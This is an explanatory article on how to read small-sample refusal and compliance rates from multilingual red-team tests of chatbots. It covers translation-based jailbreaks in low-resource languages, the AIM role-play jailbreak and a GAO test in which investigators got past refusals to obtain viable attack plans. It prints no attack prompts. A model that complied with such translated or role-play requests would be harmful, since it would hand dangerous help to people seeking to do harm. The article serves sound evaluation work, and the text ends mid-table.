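# Reading small-sample compliance rates when chatbots are red-teamed in several languages

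## How multilingual red-team tests produce compliance counts

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. To red-team a chatbot, people or programs send it requests that it should decline, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, and record what it does. Developers train chatbots to decline such requests, but mostly in English. In a multilingual red-team test, testers send the same requests in other languages to find out whether the training carries over. The result is usually a short table showing how many requests they sent in each language and how many the model declined.

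Published evidence of this kind is limited. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main conferences and workshops on language processing. For 2024, they counted 118 safety papers that covered only English and 35 that covered any other language. They also examined 24 leading models with published system reports. Twenty supported many languages, but developers reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming for only five. This leaves much room for small independent tests, some with no more than fifteen prompts per language.

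### From a request to a count

The tester starts with a list of harmful requests, often from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions in English from 2023. A human translator or a translation program then puts each request into the other languages. The final text sent to the model is the prompt. One request can yield several prompts, because the tester may phrase it in different ways or wrap it in a story.

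The system prompt and the temperature both affect how a chatbot answers a test prompt. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the chatbot's operator places ahead of the user's text. A language model writes by giving each possible next piece of text a probability and then picking one, and the temperature controls how random that pick is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable piece, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks a less probable piece, so the answers vary.

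A judge, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model, then labels each answer. An answer counts as a refusal if it declines the request and gives no substantive help, and as a compliance if it gives substantive content that responds to the harmful request. Some answers do neither, such as gibberish or a translation of the prompt, and most studies label these unclear answers separately.

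The refusal rate is the share of answers with the label "refusal", and the compliance rate is the share with the label "compliance". They add up to 100% only if no answer is unclear. Research papers more often report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the judge counts as successes. Its exact definition varies between papers.

### The studies of 2023

The question became prominent in October 2023, when two teams published tests of OpenAI's chatbots within days of each other. Both focused on low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training models.

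Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put all 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. (To jailbreak a model is to get round its safety training.) They translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 complied with 5 of the 520 requests in English (0.96%), compared with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The rates for Hmong (29%) and Guarani (16%) were lower because about two thirds of the answers in those languages were unclear, not because GPT-4 refused more.

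The figure usually quoted from this study, 79%, is the success rate for an attacker who tries each request in all four low-resource languages and needs only one of the translations to work. The four languages' individual success rates average about 35%.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, began with a small test. They machine-translated 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report into 30 languages and sent them to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. The share of unsafe answers averaged about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. The team then built a larger prompt set, MultiJail, by adding 300 prompts from a red-teaming collection by the AI company Anthropic. Native speakers translated all 315 prompts into nine languages. The team used GPT-4 to label the answers, after its labels had agreed closely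 with those of human evaluators in the small test.

On MultiJail, the same version of ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of the English prompts and 15% of the prompts in low-resource languages. For GPT-4 the figures were 0.95% and 10%. The larger test therefore still showed a gap between English and low-resource languages, but ChatGPT's low-resource rate was 15%, down from 55% on the original fifteen prompts. The translation method can explain little of that fall, since using machine translations of MultiJail raised the average over the nine languages only from 10.2% to 11.2%. The likelier causes are the choice of languages (three low-resource ones instead of ten) and the choice of prompts, because the original fifteen were written to get past safety training.

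Deng and colleagues also put AIM, a well-known role-play jailbreak written in English, in front of every prompt. ChatGPT's unsafe rate on English prompts rose from 0.63% to 72%, and the average for the other nine languages reached 81%.

Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4 at temperature 0, and six languages appear in both studies. That allows a rough cross-check of their success rates without any added jailbreak text:

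| Language | AdvBench, 520 requests, machine translation | MultiJail, 315 prompts, human translation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 0.95% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 2.54% |
| Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 3.49% |
| Thai | 10.38% | 5.08% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% |

Bengali has the highest compliance rate in both columns, and English stays below 1%. The rate for Thai is twice as high in one study as in the other. The two teams also disagree on which languages are low-resource. Yong and colleagues used a published classification based on the amount of labelled and unlabelled data, which puts Bengali in the middle group. Deng and colleagues counted a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of CommonCrawl, a large archive of web pages, and Bengali falls below that threshold.

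All these numbers describe models that OpenAI replaced long ago, and nobody should read them as rates for a chatbot of 2026. But later testers have copied the design in tests of every size.

### Fifteen prompts in five languages

The running example is one of the smaller copies, a pilot study that Khalid Yusuf Dahir put on his website in May 2026. Dahir is an independent researcher in Mogadishu and a native speaker of Somali. In *The Cliff Below Which Safety Training Vanishes*, Dahir (2026) used 15 AdvBench prompts from five categories: harmful instructions, misinformation, hate speech, privacy violations and cybersecurity. He tested them in English, French, Arabic, Swahili and Somali on a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. He ran it on his own machine at temperature 0 and collected one answer per prompt in each language, for a total of 75.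 By his account, the whole study took five hours.

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, drafted the translations, and Dahir reviewed them himself. He is frank about how much that review was worth in each language:

| Language | Refusals out of 15 | Refusal rate | Dahir's confidence in his review of the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15 | 100% | original text |
| French | 15 | 100% | low |
| Arabic | 14 | 93% | medium |
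| Swahili | 7 | 47% | low |
| Somali | 0 | 0% | high |

The judge was a keyword rule that looked for phrases refusals tend to begin with. It sorted the answers into refused, complied and ambiguous, and Dahir then reviewed the ambiguous ones by hand.

The model refused none of the fifteen Somali prompts, but it complied with only five (33%) and misunderstood the other ten. When asked for a program to hack a car's computer and cause a crash, for example, it replied with a sentence about "the technology of my clothes". Dahir attributes the five compliances to English loan words, such as *kombiyuutar* and *barnaamij* (program), that helped the model understand the prompts. But the Somali text of the car-hacking prompt contains both of those words, and the model still misunderstood it, so loan words can't be the whole explanation. Dahir doesn't report how many of the eight Swahili answers that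 were not refusals were compliances and how many were misunderstandings.

Dahir argues from these counts that safety training collapses below a threshold of language resources, the "cliff" of his title, rather than fading gradually as resources shrink. He reasons that a model refuses only when it recognises harmful intent, which it cannot do in a language it barely understands. He also reports a nearly perfect correlation between refusal rates and an index of language resources, but it is based on five data points. He writes that a Somali speaker who uses this model has no safety guarantee at all, because every harmful request "goes through". That is true only in the sense that the model refused none of the requests, since two thirds of them produced nonsense.

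Dahir calls the sample "illustrative, not conclusive", says Swahili is the weakest part of the test because of its translation, and wants a trained classifier to replace the keyword rule. He also notes that he tested only one open model at one temperature, and that its results can't be extrapolated to the large commercial chatbots that Somali speakers are more likely to use. Yet the write-up's closing lines describe safety in "current LLMs" in general as a thin English veneer.

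Later that month, Dahir (2026) followed the pilot with a larger study, *SomaliBench Eval*, that dealt with several of these points. He tested four open models on 100 pairs of English and Somali prompts, gave them all the same English system prompt, and had a version of Claude label the answers.

### What a count can be evidence for

Testers use counts like these to support three sorts of claim, often in the same paragraph.

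The most modest claim is an existence claim, that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests in Somali, and one verified case is enough to establish it. If Dahir labelled his five compliances correctly, they establish this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even with a sample of fifteen. But fifteen refusals out of fifteen in English do not show that English prompts never work. In the AIM experiment, ChatGPT declined more than 99% of the English MultiJail prompts until a paragraph of role-play was added before them.

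Suppose a test finds that a model refused 7 of 15 Swahili prompts. Concluding that the model refuses about 47% of harmful requests in Swahili is an inference from that result. It requires knowing the number of attempts and selecting prompts without regard to which ones worked. The estimate also has a margin of error, which statisticians express as a confidence interval, and with fifteen prompts that interval is wide.

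A comparison between languages needs all of this for each language, along with some assurance that only the language changed. The pilot kept the requests, the model and the temperature constant, but could not do the same for translation quality. The size of the gap also depends on what the tester counts. In Dahir's data, the refusal rates for English and Somali differ by 100 percentage points, while the compliance rates differ by 33, because the model complied with none of the English prompts and five of the Somali ones.

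### Successes without attempts

Dahir at least gives his denominators. Open red-teaming events, where participants make up their own prompts, can lack a denominator. One example is a November 2024 event at which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, brought together 54 experts from nine countries to test four models in English and eight regional languages. Their task was to draw out cultural stereotypes, a milder target than bomb-making instructions, with ordinary-looking questions. A "successful exploit" here is therefore a biased answer, not compliance in the sense used above.

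In the challenge described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), participants flagged 2,209 answers they thought were biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of those flags. The report gives success rates of 49.2% for English (408 of 829) and 67.2% for the regional languages (927 of 1,380). These percentages measure how often annotators agreed with participants, not how often the models failed, because the denominators count only flagged answers. IMDA doesn't report how many prompts participants tried without flagging the answer, so readers cannot calculate how often the models produced biased answers in any language.

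The report's summary emphasizes that regional languages made up 69.4% of all successful exploits and English 30.6%. These shares would shift if participants had spent more time on one part of the challenge. The published counts are consistent with different success rates per attempt. If participants had made 2,500 attempts in each part, the rates would be 16% in English and 37% in the regional languages. If they had made 1,000 attempts in English and 2,500 in the regional languages, the rates would be 41% and 37%, and the chatbots would look slightly worse in English.

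Other features of the event make the two parts even harder to compare. Participants earned points for each success, with bonuses for volume, and they could reuse their English prompts in the regional part. IMDA staff judged the English answers, while each country's own annotator judged the regional ones. IMDA concedes that the comparison was not like for like and calls its findings "indicative signals". The findings are still strong evidence that chatbots can give biased answers, since annotators confirmed more than a thousand of them, and 86% of the successes came after a single prompt.

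*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 4,900 pairs of English and Swahili prompts about social bias. GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English (3.4%) and none in Swahili, so refusals were rare even in English. If the paper had not stated the total, readers could mistake the drop from 169 refusals to 0 for a collapse like the one in Dahir's pilot.

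## What a count in one language says about the true rate

In the pilot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 7 of 15 Swahili prompts. With fifteen other requests of the same kind, Dahir might have counted 5 refusals, or 10. The observed 47% is an estimate of the true refusal rate. Statisticians have standard methods for estimating how far apart the two may be.

### The binomial model

Most of these methods start from the binomial model. It describes a test with n trials, each of which produces an event with the same probability p. The event can be a refusal or a compliance, as long as the tester counts one of them at a time. The probability of exactly k events is

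P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence with k events in it, and the fraction in front counts how many such sequences there are. Suppose a model refuses half of all harmful requests in some language. A test with 15 prompts will produce exactly 7 refusals about 20% of the time, and between 4 and 11 about 96% of the time. So a true refusal rate of 50% can easily be measured as anything from 27% to 73%.

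The model assumes that the tester fixes the number of trials in advance, that every trial has the same probability of an event, and that the trials are independent, so one result gives no information about the next. The second assumption can hold even at temperature 0, where the chatbot either always refuses a given prompt or never does, because chance enters through the choice of prompts. If a tester draws fifteen prompts at random from a large pool, and the chatbot would refuse 60% of the pool, each draw has a 60% chance of producing a refusal. The "true rate" is the share of that pool that the chatbot would refuse.

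Dahir chose his prompts from AdvBench to cover five categories, so they are not quite a simple random sample. If some of the prompts closely resemble each other, their results are also not independent, and the intervals below are usually too narrow.

### Why the textbook interval fails

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The procedure in most textbooks takes the observed rate, p̂ = k/n, and works out its standard error, which measures how much the observed rate typically varies from test to test:

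standard error = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The interval is p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages over many independent trials approximately follow a bell curve. For the Swahili count, the standard error is 12.9 percentage points and the interval runs from 21% to 72%.

For Somali, the observed rate is 0%, so the standard error is also 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For English, it runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, these intervals mean that fifteen prompts are enough to be certain that the model refuses every harmful request in English and none in Somali. This happens because the formula estimates the uncertainty as if the observed rate were the true rate. The Arabic count of 14 out of 15 has a different problem, because the upper limit of its interval is an impossible 106%.

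The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same weakness. It draws thousands of new samples from the recorded answers and measures how much the rate varies between them. If every recorded answer is a refusal, every new sample contains only refusals, and the interval collapses to a single point. This happened in the follow-up study, where Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 English prompts. Dahir replaced the bootstrap interval with one from a better method, which ran from 96% to 100%.

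The textbook 95% interval can also contain the true rate less than 95% of the time, even when it looks reasonable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains the true rate. With 15 trials and a true rate of 50%, it does so in only 88% of tests. More trials don't reliably help. At the same true rate, the figure is 95% for 17 trials, 90% for 18 and 92% for 40. It changes erratically because counts are whole numbers, so the possible intervals are separated by jumps.

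The shortfall is much larger when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. A model with a true refusal rate of 95% will refuse all fifteen prompts in 46% of tests. The textbook interval then has zero width at 100% and misses the true rate, so it contains the true rate in only about 54% of tests.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for the central limit theorem), found similar problems in tests of language models. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, so they knew the true rate every time. Even with 100 questions, the 95% textbook intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When they applied the formula to published results from a mathematics competition with 15 problems, some intervals shrank to a single point or went past 100%. They decline to name a sample size above which the textbook interval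 becomes safe, and argue that testers may as well use better methods at every sample size, since these are about as easy to apply.

### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval corrects the textbook method at its weak point. For every candidate rate p, it asks whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, and it works out the standard error from p itself rather than from the observed rate. The interval consists of all the candidates that pass. With z = 1.96, its limits are

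[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 7 refusals out of 15, this gives a centre of 47.3% and a half-width of 22.5 points, so the interval runs from 25% to 70%. With no refusals out of 15, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/18.84, or 20%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. Its upper limit is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have that probability, or 0 if there were no events. In the Somali case, the probability of no refusals is (1 − p)¹⁵, and setting this equal to 0.025 gives an upper limit of 21.8%. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95% if the binomial model holds, but coverage is usually higher than that,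 so the intervals are wider than necessary.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believes about the rate before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which covers rates from 0 to 1. Beta(1, 1) treats all rates as equally likely. With that prior, the updated distribution after k events in n trials is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the middle 95% of it is the interval. A tester who accepts the prior can say that the true rate lies in this interval with 95% probability. The 95% in a confidence interval describes how often the procedure produces an interval containing the true rate over many tests, although people often read it as the probability that one particular interval contains the rate.

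Here are all four methods for the pilot's refusal counts, rounded to whole percentages:

| Refusals | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, Beta(1, 1) prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali, 0 of 15 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 22% | 0 to 21% |
| Swahili, 7 of 15 | 21 to 72% | 25 to 70% | 21 to 73% | 25 to 70% |
| Arabic, 14 of 15 | 81 to 106% | 70 to 99% | 68 to 100% | 70 to 98% |
| English and French, 15 of 15 | 100 to 100% | 80 to 100% | 78 to 100% | 79 to 100% |

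The last three columns differ by a few points at most, which is very little compared with the width of the intervals. The choice of method matters more when a sample is tiny and all its results are the same. For four events in four trials, the Wilson interval starts at 51% and the Clopper-Pearson interval at 40%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be too wide. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. Clopper-Pearson still makes sense when an interval that is too narrow would be worse than one that is too wide, for instance when a safety decision depends on the upper limit.

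Bayesian intervals depend on the prior, especially when the count is zero. The upper limit for the Somali refusal rate is about 15% with the Jeffreys prior and 21% with Beta(1, 1), although statisticians intend both priors to be neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* treats such disagreements as a reason to put real information into the prior, and warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in a later decision. A red-teamer might base the prior on earlier results for the same model in a related language, but would then need to report the prior along with the count.

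### What the pilot's counts allow

The intervals weaken Dahir's case for a cliff. In *The Cliff Below Which Safety Training Vanishes*, he writes that a gradual decline would look something like 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Only one of those values, the 60% for Arabic, falls clearly outside the intervals in the table. The 80% for French and the 20% for Somali are only just inside, so the observed counts would be unlikely if these were the exact true rates. But a slightly different decline, also without a cliff, fits the counts comfortably, with true rates of 95%, 90%, 80%, 45% and 10%.

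The Somali result itself is better supported. A model that refuses no more than about a fifth of harmful requests in a language has a serious problem, whether the exact figure is 0% or 15%. But fifteen prompts are too few to support Dahir's statement that the rate is "Not low. Not declining. Zero."

In Dahir's follow-up study, Llama-3.1-8B refused 7 of 100 Somali prompts, for which he gives an interval of 3% to 12% (Wilson gives 3% to 14%). Seven per cent is well inside the pilot's range of 0 to 22%. If it were also the true rate in the pilot, a test with fifteen prompts would find no refusals about one time in three. The two tests are therefore consistent, but this is weak support for the pilot, since any count from 0 to 21 out of 100 would have agreed with it. The follow-up also used a different model version and different prompts, and had a system prompt that told the model to be harmless.

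The compliance rates agree less closely. The pilot's 5 compliances out of 15 give a Wilson interval of 15% to 58%, and the follow-up's rate was just below that range, at 12 out of 100. The follow-up's interval, 7% to 20%, overlaps with the pilot's, so chance could explain the difference, but so could the changes in model, prompts and judge.

### The rule of three

When a test finds no events, there is a shortcut for the upper limit. Suppose the true rate is p. The probability of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a result satisfies

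(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n.

Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about an operation with a complication rate of zero. They recommend it for more than 30 cases. For smaller samples it overshoots a little: with 15 prompts the rule gives 20%, while the exact solution is 18%. (The table's 22% is higher because Clopper-Pearson reserves a 2.5% chance of error for each end of the interval, whereas the rule of three puts the full 5% at the upper end.)

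In the pilot, the rule applies to English as well as to Somali. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with none of the fifteen English prompts, which is compatible with a compliance rate of up to 18%. A full run through AdvBench with no compliances would lower the limit to 3/520, or about 0.6%. If the true rate were 0.96%, as it was for GPT-4 in 2023, a test with fifteen prompts would find no compliances 87% of the time.

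### What a test without compliances is worth

An upper limit shows which rates are still possible after a clean test, meaning one with no compliances. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio to work out how far such a test should shift someone's belief that a model is safe. The paper is a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory.

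The method compares two hypotheses about the compliance rate, a higher rate p₁ and a lower rate p₀. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. For a clean test with n prompts it is

[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The updated odds in favour of the higher rate are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate.

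A clean test of fifteen prompts is 0.44 times as likely if the true rate is 10% as it is if the rate is 5%, since (0.90/0.95)¹⁵ is 0.44. If both rates seemed equally likely before the test, the probability of the 10% rate falls modestly, from 50% to 31%. Cutting the odds by a factor of ten would take 43 clean answers. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.93, so the test barely distinguishes them. For rates of 30% and 5%, it is 0.01, which is strong evidence against the higher rate. Fifteen clean answers can therefore make frequent compliance very unlikely, but they give almost no information about rare compliance.

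Kaur works through the case of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, with the lower rate always half the higher one, and also considers what happens if the test finds exactly one compliance. The preprint gives the results in bits, a logarithmic measure of evidence. Converted back into likelihood ratios, they look like this:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Ratio after no compliances | Ratio after one compliance |
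|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

In the bottom rows, compliance is so rare under both hypotheses that a clean test is likely either way and barely changes the odds. A single compliance is about twice as likely under the doubled rate, so it nearly doubles the odds in favor of that rate. In the top rows, a clean test would be surprising under the doubled rate, so it is strong evidence against it. A single compliance is the stronger evidence until the doubled rate reaches about 0.13% (1.33 in 1,000), where the two results carry equal weight. Above that, a clean test is stronger.

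The crossing point is easy to misread because it compares only the strength of the evidence, not its direction. In the top row, the expected number of compliances in 520 prompts is about five at the higher rate and two or three at the lower rate. Finding only one, like finding none, is therefore evidence for the lower rate, with a ratio of 0.15. Kaur mentions this reversal, which begins at twice the crossing rate, but in the abstract refers only to a clean result "outweighing a single reproduced failure".

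With this halving of the rate, the crossing point is roughly 0.69/n, or about 4.6% for fifteen prompts. In the example with rates of 10% and 5%, one compliance in fifteen prompts gives a ratio of 0.94, so the tester learns almost nothing about which rate is right.

All of this applies only to the pool the prompts came from. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. This is expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for harmful things, and the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. But a low compliance rate on one set of requests doesn't limit how high the rate could be on another, unless the tester has reason to think the chatbot responds similarly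 to both.

### Evidence for an existence claim

Kaur also applies likelihood ratios to existence claims, which need only one verified case. A reproduced harmful answer multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports a false success. If ε is 1 in 50, the factor is 50. A clean test hardly changes these odds when the harmful answer is rare, because even a capable model would usually pass.

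The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published an example of this kind of evidence in November 2026. Its investigators had secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), they ran four tests, one per chatbot, two seeking help with a bomb attack and two with an attack on the electrical grid. Every chatbot resisted in some way, such as by refusing or suspending the account, but the investigators got round this each time. Within twelve hours, each chatbot had supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO then asked outside experts whether the plans would work, and concluded that they were largely viable.

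Four successes in four tests are convincing evidence that determined people could get such help from these products in spring 2026, but they are nearly useless for estimating a rate. Even if we treat the tests as four independent trials with the same success rate, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 40% to 100%, and a common rate is hard to defend across four products and two scenarios. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between the chatbots.

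Counting individual answers gives a larger sample, but it measures something different. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the GAO report, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers from the test and judged that three fell short of its policies. That is less than 1%, yet GAO counted the same test as a success. OpenAI applied its own policies, while GAO asked whether the information was usable. OpenAI also counted single answers, whereas GAO was interested in what a persistent person can obtain from a whole series of them.

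The 325 answers are not 325 binomial trials either. By Brinsa's account, the investigators began with prewritten prompts, which failed on all four chatbots, and then improvised follow-ups based on each reply. They had also decided to end a test as soon as a chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without success. Earlier results therefore determine both the wording and the number of later prompts, so Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it contains. An independent repetition would need a different investigator who starts from scratch.

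The same difficulty affects OpenAI's response. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the company later sent the requests behind the 325 answers to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that this model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. But the investigators had worded those requests in response to the older model's replies, and they would presumably have tried something else if the newer model had refused.

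## Prompts, repeated answers and the effective sample size

A tester who sends each of eight prompts a hundred times collects 800 answers, more than ten times as many as in Dahir's pilot. But a chatbot that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again, so repeated answers are not independent trials. A binomial interval calculated from all 800 would be far too narrow.

### Two sources of variation

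Suppose each prompt has its own refusal probability. A chatbot might refuse a request for a bomb recipe 99% of the time and a request for a phishing email 40% of the time. The measured refusal rate then depends on which prompts the tester happened to choose and which answers the chatbot happened to give.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to separate the two. For n randomly chosen prompts with m answers each, the variance of the average is

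variance = B/n + W/(nm)

B is the between-prompt variance, or how much the refusal probability differs from prompt to prompt. W is the within-prompt variance, or how much the answers to a single prompt vary, averaged over the prompts. The standard error is the square root of the total. More answers per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both.

The correlation between two answers to the same prompt is ρ = B/(B + W). It is 0 if all prompts have the same refusal probability, and 1 if the chatbot either always refuses a given prompt or never does. With ρ, the variance becomes

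variance = (B + W)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent answers would have a variance of (B + W)/(nm), so the factor in square brackets is the price of repetition. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 8 prompts with 100 answers each and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 800/50.5, or about 16. More answers per prompt would barely help, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 16 here. At a refusal rate of 50%, the margin of error is about ±25 percentage points, compared with ±3.5 for 800 independent answers.

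The same 800 answers are worth much more if the tester spreads them over more prompts:

| Design | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 prompts, 100 answers each | 38 | 16 | 10 |
| 80 prompts, 10 answers each | 286 | 145 | 98 |
| 400 prompts, 2 answers each | 667 | 533 | 444 |
| 800 prompts, 1 answer each | 800 | 800 | 800 |

Repeated answers are more useful when ρ is low. Miller works through a case where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes ρ one third. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Even unlimited repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds.

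A tester who already has the data doesn't need to guess ρ. The simplest method is to average the answers to each prompt and then calculate the standard error from those n averages. Miller also gives a more general formula, the clustered standard error, which works when prompts have different numbers of answers. It starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of answers in the same cluster:

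SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here N is the total number of answers, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers all pairs of different answers i and j from the same cluster. If answers in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Translations form clusters too. One of Miller's examples is MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, and clustering by problem raised it to 1.62. The 2,500 questions were therefore worth about 700 independent ones. In the same way, an overall refusal rate for Dahir's pilot would be based on 75 answers but only fifteen requests. (When the aim is to compare languages, using the same requests is an advantage, because difficult requests affect both sides.)

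### Eight prompts in English and Persian

The between-prompt variance matters only if the tester wants to draw conclusions about other prompts. For the eight prompts alone, B/n drops out of the formula, and the margin of error in the example shrinks from ±25 points to ±2.5. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes in the same way between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy over a wider population of similar questions. Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the narrower margin is rarely appropriate. It suits a driving test with published questions, but most evaluations are meant to measure more than performance on the questions they contain.

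In July 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, published *Lost in Translation*, a comparison that depends heavily on this distinction. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about antisemitism and the Iran war, sending each prompt to each chatbot ten times in English and ten times in Persian. ADL reports eight prompts and 800 answers, but eight prompts would have produced only 640. It probably used ten, because ten prompts would have produced 800 answers and the appendix quotes an answer to a "Prompt 10".

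The researchers translated the Persian answers into English with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a native speaker checked a random 20 of the translations, plus some that the report discusses. GPT-4.1 then summarised the answers to suggest themes, and the researchers read each set and described the patterns they saw. They did not score the answers as refusals or compliances, so the study has no refusal rates from which to calculate a language gap or ρ.

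Some of the differences between languages are large. Gemini's English answers always identified "Jewlike" as an antisemitic term, but its Persian answers rarely, if ever, did. ChatGPT supplied nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian.

ADL prints three of Claude's Persian answers to a question about American deaths in the war. One described the war and the casualties, but another said that there was officially no direct war between the two countries. If ADL had collected only one answer per prompt, it could have reported either and missed the disagreement.

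These findings hold for the prompts ADL used and the versions of the four chatbots it tested in March 2026. In its press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), ADL makes the much broader claim that the chatbots fail "without exception" to reject antisemitism as effectively in Persian as in English, and quotes an ADL director who calls the gaps "systemic failures".

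Eight or ten prompts can't establish that chatbots generally do better in English than in Persian. Each chatbot gave 80 or 100 answers per language, equivalent to about 15 or 18 independent answers if the correlation between answers to the same prompt is ρ = 0.5. Even if English had done better on all eight randomly chosen prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of such prompts on which English does better would start at 68%.

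ADL also didn't choose its prompts at random. The researchers had in mind a user who had encountered conspiracy theories, and they deliberately included derogatory terms that are well known in Iran but perhaps not in the United States. According to ADL, the Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common adjective, which makes a chatbot less likely to comment on it. More answers to that prompt would not show how chatbots respond to other antisemitic questions. Testing four chatbots doesn't help much either, because all four received the same prompts. ADL acknowledges that its choice of prompts limits how far the findings apply to everyday, neutral questions.

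Even the missing links in the Persian answers may count as a single observation, because they could all have the same cause. If ChatGPT searched the web for the English questions but not for the Persian ones, that could explain why none of the Persian answers had links, and perhaps why some were out of date.

### How much answers to one prompt vary

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently four small open models respond to harmful requests in English. He sent them 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. (A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random picks.) Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or a compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose five answers at the same temperature did not all receive the same label:

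| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
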